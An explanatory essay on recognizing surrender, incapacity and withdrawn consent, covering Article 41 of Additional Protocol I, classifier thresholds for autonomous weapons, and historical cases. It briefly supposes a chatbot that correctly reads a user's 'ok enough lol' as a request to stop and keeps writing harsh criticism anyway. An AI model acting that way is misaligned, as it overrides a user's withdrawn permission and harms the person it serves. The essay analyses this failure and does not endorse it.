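# Recognizing surrender, injury and withdrawal: how AI systems can tell that what they may do to a person has changed

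## How a person's status can change during an interaction

What one party may do to another can change during an interaction. The enemy may lawfully shoot a soldier who is firing from a trench, but nobody may shoot the soldier after he drops the rifle and raises both hands. The enemy may also shoot a fighter in combat, but probably nobody may do so after a shell fragment hits the fighter, who falls, crawls a little way and stops moving. A writer who asks a chatbot for harsh criticism of a short story gives it permission to be brutal. If the writer says "ok enough lol" after three rounds, they have probably withdrawn that permission, although the "lol" leaves some doubt.

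Written rules on surrender go back at least to 1863, when President Lincoln issued the Lieber Code to Union forces in the American Civil War. It forbade them to refuse quarter, which meant that they could not attack enemies who had surrendered. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) treats the Code as the first attempt to codify the law of war. The international rules on conduct in war that have developed since are called the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law. Conversation has no comparably detailed rules. In both settings, one of the parties may now be a machine, such as an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, or a chatbot whose user has changed their mind.

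### Event, signal, recognition and response

A person's normative status is what others may, must or must not do to that person at a given moment. It is not a physical property. A soldier who has just raised both hands in surrender may be as strong as two seconds earlier, with a rifle still within reach, but what the enemy may do to the soldier has changed.

People easily confuse four things that happen when a person's status changes. The status-changing event is the act or fact that alters the person's status. The signal is the observable evidence of that event. Recognition is the other side's conclusion that the status has changed, and the response is what that side then does about it.

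| Case | Event | Signal | Recognition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldier | Gives up the fight and submits | Raised hands, rifle on the ground | An attacker sees the hands and understands | Hold fire |
| Fighter | Loses consciousness | Lies still | An attacker concludes that the fighter cannot fight back | Hold fire |
| Chatbot user | Takes back permission for harshness | "ok enough lol" | The chatbot classes the message as a request to stop | Drop the harsh tone, or ask |

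A person's status can change without an attacker noticing or responding, and a person can also fake a change. A fighter who passes out behind a wall gives no visible signal, while one who lies still may be awake and waiting. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, lists feigned surrender and feigned incapacity as examples of perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. Even when the signal is real, an attacker may be looking the other way, or may see the raised hands, understand them and fire anyway.

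Failing to detect a signal and failing to act on it need different remedies. A better camera may help a system detect a signal that is hard to see, but better detection won't help a chatbot that correctly classifies "ok enough lol" as a request to stop and then writes a fourth paragraph as cruel as the third.

### Changes by choice and changes that simply happen

Unlike the fighter, the soldier and the writer change their own status on purpose. Philosophers call the capacity to do this deliberately a normative power. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, defines these powers as capacities to create reasons "by our willing or say-so", and gives promising, consenting and forgiving as the standard examples. *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) gives a definition closer to the idea of status, as the power to create, nullify or modify obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

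Chang's contrast is with a boulder that falls onto a path. Anyone coming along the path now has a reason to swerve, but nobody created that reason by willing it. An injury is like the boulder. Surrender is not among Chang's examples, but it has the same shape as consent, since the soldier makes it wrong to shoot by deliberately showing an intention to give up. (Capture fits neither description well, because the enemy brings it about.)

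Some philosophers doubt that changing one's status by choice involves any special power. T. M. Scanlon, as Chang reports, explains promising by a general principle of fidelity, so that a promise creates reasons in much the same way as any other act. This dispute hardly matters for detection. People who change their status by choice can usually help the other side notice by shouting, waving something white, repeating the message or answering a question. An unconscious fighter can do none of this, so the observer has to notice the change without help.

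A harder dispute is about when a chosen change takes effect. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes two main views of consent. On the mental state view, a person consents as soon as they inwardly waive the right in question, and telling anyone only reports a change that has already happened. On the behavioural view, nothing changes until the person communicates the waiver or at least tries to. On David Owens's account of normative powers, which Liberman (2020) quotes, people change an obligation by "intentionally communicating the intention of hereby so doing".

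Some versions of the behavioural view also require the other party to understand the message. Renzo objects that this would leave people's control over their own rights to luck. If the owner of a bicycle said "you can borrow it" while the borrower was distracted, or sent permission in an email that a spam filter caught, the consent would fail through no fault of the owner. Renzo takes an intermediate position, that full consent needs both the right state of mind in the person giving it and a sensitivity to that state of mind in the other person. Without that sensitivity the consent is "defective", which can leave a duty to apologize or explain.

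Renzo is writing about giving consent. A requirement that the listener understand seems even worse when someone withdraws consent, because an inattentive listener would keep the permission for as long as they weren't paying attention.

Under the treaty text, a surrendering soldier must clearly express the intention to surrender, so a soldier who has privately decided to give up but still aims a rifle has not yet changed status. In surrender, the change in status and its signal therefore almost coincide. With injury, the two are entirely separate, because a fighter who falls unconscious has changed status whether or not there is any outward sign.

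### Article 41 and the customary rule

Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I* concerns the enemy who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of combat". Its first paragraph forbids attacks on any person "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. The second paragraph gives three routes to that status:

- capture, when the person is "in the power of an adverse Party";
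- surrender, when the person "clearly expresses an intention to surrender";
- incapacity, when the person "has been rendered unconscious or is otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness", and for that reason has no means of self-defence.

In all three cases, the protection holds only if the person "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape". Under the third paragraph, captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

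The logic of the second paragraph is compact enough to write as a formula:

protected = (captured OR surrendering OR incapacitated) AND no hostile act AND no attempt to escape

Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the conditions for hors de combat status are joined by "or", so meeting one is enough. An unconscious fighter qualifies without surrendering, as does an uninjured soldier who surrenders. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) mentions raised hands, discarded weapons, a white flag or "any other suitable fashion" as ways to signal surrender, but DCAF, a Geneva centre concerned with the governance of security forces, finds no comprehensive guidance on these signals in the law.

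Umbrello and Wood observe that the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 make its protection more objective than some others in the law of war, since it applies even when the enemy fails to notice the person's status. But the phrase "in the circumstances" limits the protection, because smoke, darkness and distance all affect what anyone could have recognized. Article 41 also has no rule for cases of doubt, whereas Article 50 of the same treaty requires the other side to assume that someone is a civilian if their status is doubtful.

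Incapacity protects a fighter knocked unconscious by a blast, but, as Umbrello and Wood note, a soldier asleep in barracks is not protected. Both are equally helpless, and they may look alike to a sensor. A program that detected helplessness perfectly would therefore still give the wrong legal answer for one of them.

Umbrello and Wood also test the capture route with an invented case from the First Gulf War. A Coalition tank brigade meets Iraqi infantry who have rifles, no radio and no way of damaging a tank. The Iraqis have not surrendered and nobody is wounded, but Umbrello and Wood hold that they are out of combat because they are powerless. If Coalition foot soldiers join the tanks, the Iraqis can kill someone again, so they lose the protection without having done anything. The obvious objection is that an enemy may lawfully bomb a supply train full of troops far from the front, although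 the troops can do nothing about it. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer, and reply that the law on *hors de combat* status is not fully coherent. That is a weak defence, and by their own account their reading protects more people than the usual one. Still, if they are even partly right, a person's status can depend on the forces nearby and cannot be judged by looking at that person alone.

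The status requires fairly little of the other side. The tank crews must not attack the Iraqis, but Umbrello and Wood stress that they need not take them prisoner and may disarm them or simply drive on. The ICRC adds a duty of humane treatment. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, explains that soldiers who lay down their arms do not become prisoners of war until the enemy has them in its power, and that without Article 41 they would be unprotected until then.

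Buchan gives two reasons for protecting people who surrender. They no longer pose a military threat, so there is no military need to attack them, and attacking them anyway would be an affront to human dignity. Protection also gives soldiers a reason to surrender. Without it, battles would go on to the last survivor.

*Additional Protocol I* binds the 175 states that had ratified it as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. It covers only international armed conflicts, which are mainly wars between states but include certain wars against colonial rule, foreign occupation and racist regimes.

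Customary law fills much of the gap. Customary rules arise when states widely follow a practice believing that the law requires it, and they generally bind even states that have not joined a relevant treaty. The relevant rule here is Rule 47 in the ICRC's study of customary law. Buchan explains that it applies in civil wars as well as international ones. It has the same three routes and the same proviso, and it lists shipwreck alongside unconsciousness, wounds and sickness.

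Rule 47 prohibits attacks on persons "recognized as *hors de combat*" but does not mention persons who "should be recognized" as such. Read literally, it would excuse an attacker who carelessly failed to see a white flag. Buchan reads the law of surrender more broadly, and his test includes whether the opposing force could reasonably have discerned the offer to surrender.

### Classifiers and their two errors

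Machine recognition usually relies on a classifier, a program that sorts observations into categories, typically by giving each category a probability. From a video image of the soldier in the trench, a classifier might produce 0.7 for "surrendering" and 0.3 for "still fighting". To turn these probabilities into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the probability of surrender at which the system starts to treat the person as protected. A weapon with a threshold of 0.5 would hold its fire on this soldier, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would shoot.

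A miss is a failure to detect that a person has become protected. A false alarm is treating a person as newly protected when nothing has changed. Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging someone as protected reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system observes 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 50 have surrendered. At a threshold of 0.9, it might correctly flag 30 of the 50 and wrongly flag 5 of the other 950, which makes 20 misses and 5 false alarms. At 0.3, it might correctly flag 48 and wrongly flag 95, which reduces the misses to 2 but raises the false alarms to 95.

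Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the person has become protected, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Treating the person as protected does less expected harm whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which works out as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1, and the system should hold back even when it is fairly likely that nothing has changed. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 70% of the cases rated 0.7 really are surrenders. It also assumes that somebody can put numbers on the harms, and there are none in Article 41. In the chatbot case, a false alarm does little harm because the writer only gets gentler comments than they wanted and can complain. In battle, a soldier who holds fire because of a false alarm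 may be killed.

A low surrender score is not by itself a defence for attacking someone. A man standing in the open with his hands up "should be recognized" as surrendering, even if a poor classifier gives him a score of 0.05.

### Why one judgment at the start is not enough

Even a perfectly accurate classifier will miss changes in a person's status if it runs only once. Suppose a weapon's software correctly identifies an armed soldier at noon as someone the weapon may attack. Twenty seconds later the soldier drops the rifle and raises both hands, and twenty seconds after that the weapon fires. By then the identification is wrong. Greater accuracy at noon could not have prevented the error, because the soldier had not yet shown any sign of surrender. Only a second check, made after the surrender and early enough to stop the attack, could have prevented it.

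Many statuses in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions last only while some condition holds. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 42, the status of a pilot who parachutes from a stricken aircraft can change several times in a few minutes. An enemy may attack the pilot in the cockpit, but not during the parachute descent. Once the pilot lands in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy must give an opportunity to surrender before attacking, unless the pilot is plainly engaging in a hostile act.

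A person can also lose protection after gaining it. Under the proviso in Article 41, a soldier who surrenders and then grabs a rifle becomes a lawful target again. The system therefore has to keep watching a person after marking them as protected, and how it should weigh each new observation against the earlier ones is a separate problem.

It is easy to build the same mistake into a chatbot. The writer's opening request for harsh criticism was a permission, which the writer could withdraw at any point, even in words as offhand as "ok enough lol". A program that stored the request as a setting would keep criticizing harshly after that. If the next message is "fine, one more round", the permission is back, and a program that had stored "wants kindness" as a setting would be too gentle.

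## What counts as surrendering

Article 41 protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but it gives no description of how to do so. Buchan looked for an answer in military manuals, the handbooks that states write for their own forces, because international lawyers treat these as evidence of how states understand the rules. Nearly all of them forbid attacks on people who have surrendered, but few explain what surrendering involves. Disputed surrenders have also seldom forced governments to take a position, so Buchan calls his conclusions tentative. He proposes a test with three questions:

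1. Has the person performed a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to take part in the fighting?
2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to discern the offer of surrender?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

A surrender takes legal effect only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The test applies to fighting on land, since ships and aircraft have their own rules. The first and third questions are about the person surrendering, and the second is about what the enemy could have noticed. A person can raise their hands in a second, but they must continue to submit for as long as the captor is giving orders.

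### The positive act

Soldiers have to do something to surrender because the law otherwise lets the enemy attack them at almost any time. Under *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), a field manual of the US Army and Marine Corps, a combatant who is not *hors de combat* is a lawful target anywhere outside neutral territory, whatever the combatant is doing. A soldier who is only eating breakfast or retreating has not surrendered. According to the *Law of Armed Conflict Deskbook*, a US legal handbook that Buchan quotes, the surrendering party must make the intention "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal". The law does not generally require attackers to offer a chance to surrender first, even when the other side is hopelessly outgunned.

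Most civilians cannot surrender in the legal sense. They are not taking part in the fighting, so nobody may target them and they have no part in it to give up. A civilian who picks up a rifle and joins in can surrender in the same way as a soldier.

States most widely accept laying down weapons and raising both hands as surrender. Buchan finds this act in the manuals of the United States, France, Belgium, Cameroon, Benin and Chad, among others. The official commentary on Additional Protocol I describes the same act, and adds that a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising their arms while still carrying weapons. A visible rifle therefore doesn't rule out surrender. The Dominican Republic's manual also accepts yelling to cease fire.

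Other kinds of unit have to improvise a way to show that they are surrendering. In *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) suggest that a tank commander might turn the main gun away from the enemy and have the crew climb out. They find no universally accepted standard for pilots, although a pilot can announce the surrender by radio, jettison weapons or lower the landing gear.

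### The white flag

Most people would probably say that a white flag means surrender, but states disagree about it. Buchan reports these positions:

| State | Position in its military manuals |
| --- | --- |
| United States | A white flag signals a desire to negotiate and has no other legal meaning |
| Canada | It does not necessarily express an intent to surrender |
| France | Waving it expresses surrender, as do raising hands and throwing down weapons |
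| United Kingdom | Its only legal meaning is a wish to communicate, but in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action |

Belgium and Cameroon take the French view, and Côte d'Ivoire is close to Canada.

The American reading rests on an old practice. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an envoy called a *parlementaire* could cross the battlefield under a white flag to negotiate, and the enemy was not allowed to attack the envoy while doing so. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* lists parlementaires separately from combatants who are *hors de combat*. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, as reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, likewise distinguishes between faking a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce and faking a surrender. The person holding the flag may even be demanding that the other side surrender, as German officers did at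 the start of the Battle of the Bulge in 1944, according to *When did the white flag become associated with surrender*.

Buchan concludes that international law does not recognize waving a white flag as a method of surrender, and that the manuals which treat it as one are wrong. The evidence seems too weak for that, since states are split and the ICRC includes the white flag in its definition of surrender. It would be fairer to call the law unsettled. The British compromise is probably closest to how soldiers use the flag. A white flag over a headquarters may well be a request for talks, but a white shirt on a stick above a foxhole during a firefight almost certainly is not.

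The disagreement over what the flag means matters less in the first few seconds than it appears to. Jasutis and colleagues advise that, whatever it means, the side showing the flag must stop firing and the other side should then stop too. Deciding which side should approach the other after that is harder.

### Goose Green

Buchan quotes the US *Deskbook*'s account of an incident at Goose Green, during the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. When some of the Argentines showed a white flag, a British lieutenant went forward with two soldiers to take what looked like a surrender, and enemy fire killed all three. The incident is disputed, but in the *Deskbook*'s view, one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not.

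Whether killing the British soldiers was treachery depends on who fired. It arguably was if the men who raised the flag fired. If other Argentines fired without knowing about the flag, nobody had faked a surrender, because one group had offered to surrender while the other was still lawfully fighting.

Both can be true at once because surrender, as the ICRC defines it, is an act of isolated soldiers or members of a formation, whereas capitulation is an agreement between opposing parties. A few men with a flag can therefore surrender only for themselves, not for the soldiers in the next trench. Jasutis and colleagues work through a similar case, in which several enemy soldiers 50 metres away leave their trenches, lay down their weapons and raise their hands while others keep shooting. Those who have surrendered are protected, though they may still get caught in the crossfire, as a wounded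 soldier might, and the battle continues against the rest. By this reasoning, the British at Goose Green would have been allowed to fire back at whoever was shooting but not at men who were really surrendering, provided they could tell the two apart.

The *Deskbook* concludes from the deaths that a white flag indicates only a desire to negotiate, and that whoever hoists it has to come forward. The incident doesn't support the first conclusion. The shots may have come from soldiers who had not raised the flag, so the three men could have died in the same way even if everyone had agreed that it meant surrender. The advice about coming forward is sound whether the flag means surrender or only a desire to negotiate.

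According to Buchan, who relies on notes of a 1997 meeting with a former British Director of Army Legal Services, the Director took a similar position during the Falklands War. If some of the enemy had surrendered but others were still firing, British troops could stay where they were and order the surrendered soldiers to advance. Soldiers who refused a reasonable order of this kind would be refusing to submit, and so would become lawful targets again.

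The order was reasonable only if it did not put the surrendering soldiers at risk from crossfire. That condition greatly limits the advice, which is meant for situations where somebody is still shooting. It still allows ordering people along a sheltered route or waiting until the fire dies down.

### Sparrow's three intentions

The question at Goose Green was partly what the men with the flag meant by it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow puts intention at the centre of surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, is mainly concerned with whether autonomous weapons could recognize surrender, but his analysis applies to human observers too. It runs roughly as follows:

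1. The actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and between types of military unit, and the two sides in a conflict may have different conventions in mind.
2. Recognizing surrender is therefore fundamentally a matter of recognizing an intention.
3. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to come under the enemy's control.
4. The person also intends to signal this, so that others perceive the intention to stop.
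5. Finally, the person intends to make it negligent or unreasonable for the enemy to miss it.

The last intention is the least obvious. Imagine a soldier who wants to give up and leaves his rifle on top of the trench wall, hoping the enemy will take the hint. He wants to stop fighting and wants them to notice, but he has not tried to put them in the wrong if they don't. Sparrow would presumably say he has not surrendered yet.

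Sparrow thinks the last intention is necessary because surrender has a "performative" aspect. Performatives, a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin, are utterances such as "I promise", which do the thing they describe instead of reporting it. They work only under certain background conditions, which Austin called felicity conditions. Sparrow says the most obvious one for surrender is a genuine intent to stop fighting. When the conditions hold, indicating surrender is itself surrendering, and it turns a lawful target into an unlawful one.

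Signals of surrender vary, but that may not mean an observer has to read intentions. If ships surrender by lowering their flag and infantry by raising their hands, the observer may only need to know both conventions. Reading intentions becomes unavoidable when there is no shared convention, or when each side follows a different one, as with the white flag. It is also hard to believe that a terrified conscript with his hands in the air is thinking about what would count as negligence. Sparrow's account is more plausible if using a well-known signal is enough to show the last intention, whether or not the person has put it into words.

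### Is the public act enough?

On a rival view, surrender depends only on the act that the enemy can see, whatever the state of mind behind it. The ICRC's definition leans toward this view, describing surrender as a "unilateral act" by which soldiers clearly express their intention to stop fighting. The test in Article 41 also depends on what the person "expresses".

*Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), a case at the European Court of Human Rights, gives the rival view some support. According to the summary by Jasutis and colleagues, Tamás Kaszás was leading a group of insurgents during the 1956 uprising in Budapest, and one of them said that they were unarmed. But Kaszás had a handgun hidden in his coat. When this came out, the same insurgent asked him to surrender it, and a heated argument followed. Kaszás then drew the gun, and men on the government side shot him.

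A man who draws a pistol may be about to hand it over or fire it, and the Court treated Kaszás's intentions as unknown. It did not have to determine them, because any intention to surrender had to be "signalled in a clear and unequivocal way", by laying down arms and raising hands or at the very least by raising hands, and Kaszás had done neither. The case shows that an intention to surrender is not enough without a clear act, but leaves open whether a clear act is enough without the intention, the question on which Sparrow and the rival view disagree.

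Suppose that four soldiers come out with their hands up, planning to shoot whoever approaches. On Sparrow's account, they have not surrendered and remain lawful targets throughout, because they do not intend to stop fighting. But an enemy who has no reason to suspect a trick must still hold fire, because the four look just like soldiers who are really surrendering. Sparrow accepts that troops may attack people making the usual signs of surrender when it is reasonable to conclude that the signs are a trick. If the public act alone is enough to count as surrender, the four gain protection when they raise their hands and lose it when they commit a hostile act.

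Usually this makes no difference to what the enemy should do, but it would if the enemy had intercepted a radio message describing the plan. On Sparrow's account, the enemy could then fire at once. If the public act alone counts as surrender, the enemy would have to wait for someone to reach for a weapon, or else treat the pretence itself as a hostile act. The second option removes most of the disagreement between the two views.

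The opposite case, a startled soldier who throws up his hands before he has decided anything, is harder for Sparrow. The soldier has none of the three intentions, but it would be appalling to shoot him and then argue that he had not made up his mind. Buchan's formula handles both cases fairly well. Showing an intent to surrender creates a rebuttable presumption that a person is *hors de combat*, so others must treat them that way until there is good evidence against it. Buchan has in mind evidence from later conduct, such as an attempt to escape, but an intercepted plan could plausibly count too. The startled soldier would keep his protection because nothing he has done counts against the presumption.

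Suppose a soldier in a smoke-filled trench puts down his rifle and raises his hands, but the attackers cannot see him. He may have all of Sparrow's intentions, but he has not achieved what the last one aims at, since the attackers aren't negligent in missing him. Buchan holds that such an offer of surrender can be valid and still leave the attackers free to keep firing, because from their side the threat remains. If the smoke clears and his hands are still up, they have to stop, and he doesn't need to do anything more. An attacker with a better view may have to hold fire even before the smoke clears.

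States and lawyers also disagree about whether the enemy must be able to accept a surrender. Under the US manual, an offer of surrender protects someone only if the opposing party can feasibly accept it. In one American example, a soldier in an infantry assault throws down his weapon and raises his arms 50 metres from the enemy's defensive position, while his unit keeps attacking. He cannot reasonably expect the defenders to process his surrender while they are fighting off everyone else. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition, and that the word "offer" wrongly suggests that the enemy may decline. They seem right about the text. To protect the soldier, the defenders need only stop aiming at him, which they can do without leaving their positions to collect him.

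### Submission and the loss of protection

A soldier who has surrendered must continue to act accordingly. The Hague Regulations refer to an enemy who has "surrendered at discretion", meaning without conditions. In Mosul in 2017, Iraqi forces told Islamic State fighters who were claiming to surrender to come out in small groups. The fighters refused, and Jasutis and colleagues treat the refusal as a breach of this requirement. They also report that the fighters were feigning surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. The order established who was in charge, and the fighters' response to it gave the Iraqis some evidence of their intentions.

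An attempt to escape or a "hostile act" ends the protection, but neither Article 41 nor the customary rule defines a hostile act. The official commentary on the Protocol gives examples: resuming combat when the opportunity arises, trying to communicate with one's own side, and destroying installations or equipment. New Zealand's manual has a similar list, which includes destroying codes. Destroying codes injures nobody, so these sources do not limit hostile acts to violence. The US manual is broader and includes "resistance" and "manifestations of hostile intent".

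Buchan reads state practice more broadly still. On his view, surrendered soldiers who refuse to kneel, lie down, stand still or keep silent have failed to submit, and the enemy may attack them again. He adds that captors presumably may make only reasonable demands, and that they cannot treat captives as hostile for refusing orders to go into danger or shoot civilians.

Even with those limits, the reading is hard to accept. The practice Buchan cites for it comes from American manuals and the British advice from the Falklands. The American passages mostly require that an offer of surrender be unconditional, which is not the same as permitting an attack on every captive who later disobeys. The reading also fits poorly with Buchan's own explanation that surrender protects people because they no longer pose a threat. A prisoner who won't stop talking is no more dangerous than a silent one, and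 someone who fails to kneel may not have understood the order.

Jasutis and colleagues are more restrictive. In one of their exercises, 20 soldiers surrender, and two resist while their captors are restraining them. One is unarmed, and the other pulls out a hidden weapon and uses a fellow prisoner as a shield. Jasutis and colleagues answer that the captors must not "attack" either man, but may use all reasonable and necessary means of restraint. Elsewhere they allow deadly force as a last resort against an imminent deadly threat, and accept that it may be necessary to shoot both the gunman and his human shield. The ban on attack may therefore make little difference for the gunman, but it matters for the unarmed man. He might be a lawful target again on Buchan's reading, whereas Jasutis and colleagues allow his captors to use only the force they need to restrain him.

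The two approaches are easier to reconcile if distance matters. When soldiers 200 metres away ignore an order to stop, the enemy has few other ways to find out what they intend or to control them, whereas captors who already have hold of a prisoner have many.

Attempted escape raises the same problem. Buchan treats a person who tries to escape as a lawful target again, while Jasutis and colleagues allow only the force needed to end the attempt. In another of their exercises, 40 soldiers lay down their weapons 200 metres from the enemy and walk forward, and at 50 metres half of them start to run. They may be charging or fleeing fire from their own side. Jasutis and colleagues think it matters whether anyone had told the soldiers to approach slowly. If the context suggests a trick, the enemy may attack the runners, but must judge separately whether the other 20 still mean to surrender.

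People who surrender sometimes run because of what their captors do. In Jasutis and colleagues' account of the Malmedy massacre of December 1944, a German officer began shooting at American soldiers who were surrendering, and the Americans panicked and were shot as they fled. It would be perverse to count their flight as an escape attempt that cost them their protection.

Fighting again after a surrender is not always a breach of it. The enemy is not obliged to take prisoners, and sometimes has no unit close enough to do so. Sparrow argues that soldiers who are not taken prisoner may take up arms again after a reasonable time. He also warns that an enemy who expects this may start to treat every such surrender as a trick. He cites the military ethicist Stephen Coleman's stricter view that people cannot surrender unless a unit is there to accept the surrender and take control of them. That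 would remove the temptation, but people with no such unit nearby could not save themselves by surrendering.

Someone who loses protection can regain it. The official commentary, quoted by Jasutis and colleagues, says the enemy may respond to a hostile act with countermeasures only until the person is, or should be, recognized as *hors de combat* "once again". If a prisoner who has grabbed a rifle drops it and puts his hands back up, the enemy must stop shooting.

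## When the other side should notice a surrender

Because Article 41 includes the words "should be recognized", an attacker who honestly missed a pair of raised hands may still have broken the rule. The second question in Buchan's test is therefore whether a reasonable combatant in those circumstances would have been expected to notice the offer of surrender.

### The reasonable combatant

The test is whether a competent soldier in the attacker's place, with the same light, noise, equipment and time, would have seen the hands. If so, the attacker should have seen them too, however tired or distracted he was. If the competent soldier would have missed them, the attacker did nothing unlawful by firing. But anyone who does see the surrender has to hold fire, even if the rest of the unit would have missed it.

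Buchan writes that troops who run into the enemy at speed and at night may have no reasonable chance of spotting an offer of surrender, while a commander who has the enemy pinned down is better placed to see one. Distance, terrain or bad weather may still hide the offer, so "should be recognized" requires the commander to take feasible steps to check before attacking, such as using night-vision goggles or good binoculars if they are readily available.

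Buchan adds that the checking must not compromise military objectives. That proviso could cancel the duty to check, because nearly every delay disadvantages an attacker in some way. It makes more sense if the disadvantage has to be serious, such as losing the position or exposing troops to fire.

Under the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, a surrender must be genuine, clear and unconditional, and the enemy must be able to accept it in the circumstances. Majors William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach law at American military colleges, discuss these conditions in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They say the surrendering party is responsible for making the surrender clear. They also quote the manual's rule that nobody may refuse an offer of surrender because guarding or caring for the prisoners would be inconvenient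 or impractical.

### What to do with doubt

An attacker may look as carefully as the circumstances allow and still be unsure. Suppose a man has put down his rifle and half raised his arms, and the attacker thinks there is a 40% chance he is surrendering.

The *Oslo Manual*, a restatement of the law by a group of experts, lets the attacker fire in some cases like this. According to Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's summary of its commentary, the attacker has no duty to presume a surrender unless the enemy clearly expresses a genuine intent to surrender. The experts expect the attacker to weigh the time available, the risk to his own side and the enemy's record of faking surrender. They also expect him to make reasonable efforts to clarify an unclear offer if circumstances permit, so he may have to shout an order or wait a few seconds before firing.

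This is the opposite of the presumption of civilian status in Article 50. The two rules differ because a civilian begins protected and a soldier begins as a lawful target. The difference also has a practical basis, because enemy fighters can easily create doubt. If any doubt obliged attackers to hold fire, a fighter could gain an advantage by half-raising an arm.

An attacker who is unsure whether someone has surrendered must still check. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking them. Since the Protocol prohibits attacks on people who have surrendered, the duty to verify seems to cover them too, but there is no presumption to settle cases in which verification fails. In July 2023 the Defense Department revised what its manual says about verification and presumptions,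 as its general counsel announced in Krass (2023), *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but the revision addressed the presumption of civilian status, not surrender.

The law comes close to presuming surrender in one case. The official commentary on the Protocol, in extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network, assumes that an airman whose aircraft has been shot down intends to surrender. This helps explain why he must get a chance to surrender after landing. The assumption is sensible, since someone who has parachuted into enemy territory seldom has a better option.

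Doubt about whether somebody gave a signal also differs from doubt about whether they meant it. The *Oslo Manual*'s experts say there is no duty to presume surrender while discussing whether an offer is genuine, so on a literal reading an attacker who sees a clear surrender could fire because he suspects a trick. Buchan's rebuttable presumption would not allow this, since suspicion without evidence would not rebut it. His approach seems better, because soldiers nearly always distrust the enemy somewhat, and that distrust would otherwise be reason enough to ignore any surrender.

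### Two ships under fire

Courts have rarely had to decide whether an attacker should have noticed a surrender. A British military court in Hamburg did so in May 1947, when it tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who had commanded German armed raiders in the North Atlantic. Two of the charges were that he kept firing on British merchant ships after they had surrendered. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's law report, *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell*, gives the evidence on both ships.

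| | *Davisian* | *Empire Dawn* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions | Daylight, July 1940 | Night, September 1942 |
| Movement | Stopped its engines | Kept moving forward |
| Signal | Hoisted a pennant to answer the raider's order not to use its radio | Captain signalled with a torch, which may not have worked, near a burning bridge |
| Alleged firing afterwards | 15 minutes, wounding 8 or 10 of the crew | While the crew lowered the lifeboats, killing several |
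| Verdict | Guilty | Not guilty |

The raider's first salvo had destroyed the *Empire Dawn*'s wireless and the *Davisian*'s aerial, so the captains had to communicate by other means. A British and a German naval officer gave expert evidence on how a ship should show that it is surrendering, and largely agreed. The ship should stop its engines and answer any signal, by pennant in daylight or by torch at night. Its crew should stay away from the guns and take to the boats. It may show a white flag, and at night it should switch on all its lights.

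The law report explains the two verdicts by the fact that the *Davisian* did most of this and the *Empire Dawn* did little of it. The first salvo had left the *Empire Dawn* powerless, so the result is fairly harsh on its crew. But von Ruchteschell's lawyers argued that nobody on the raider could have seen a torch against the blaze while blinded by the flash of their own guns. If true, that is a good answer under the reasonable combatant test.

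Von Ruchteschell's defence over the *Davisian* was that men had run towards the ship's gun, and his log included an entry about this. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, asked whether the men might only have been sheltering from the raider's fire. The raider had crossed to the other side of the ship while firing across the deck to hurry the crew into the boats, so the attack may have caused the movement that von Ruchteschell took for resistance. The court seems not to have believed his account. A reasonable combatant would presumably consider how his own fire affects people's behaviour.

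The Judge Advocate also advised that, even if no signal from the *Empire Dawn* had reached the raider, the court could convict von Ruchteschell if he had "deliberately or recklessly avoided any question of surrender" by making it impossible to send one. Without such a rule, an attacker could escape the duty to notice a surrender by firing so heavily that nobody could offer one.

### Iraq, 1991

In February 1991, American forces attacking Iraqi positions near the Kuwaiti border used ploughs to fill in trenches with soldiers still inside. The Defense Department defended this tactic in a 1992 report to Congress. The ICRC's *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War* reprints the report with critical questions for students.

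According to the Defense Department, the 1st Infantry Division first drove through the Iraqi earthworks and minefields, and many Iraqis surrendered at that stage. The division then positioned its vehicles astride the trench lines. Tanks and armoured earthmovers used their blades to fill in the trenches while infantry fighting vehicles gave covering fire. More Iraqis surrendered as this went on, and others died under the earth. By nightfall the division had taken hundreds of prisoners and suffered very few casualties.

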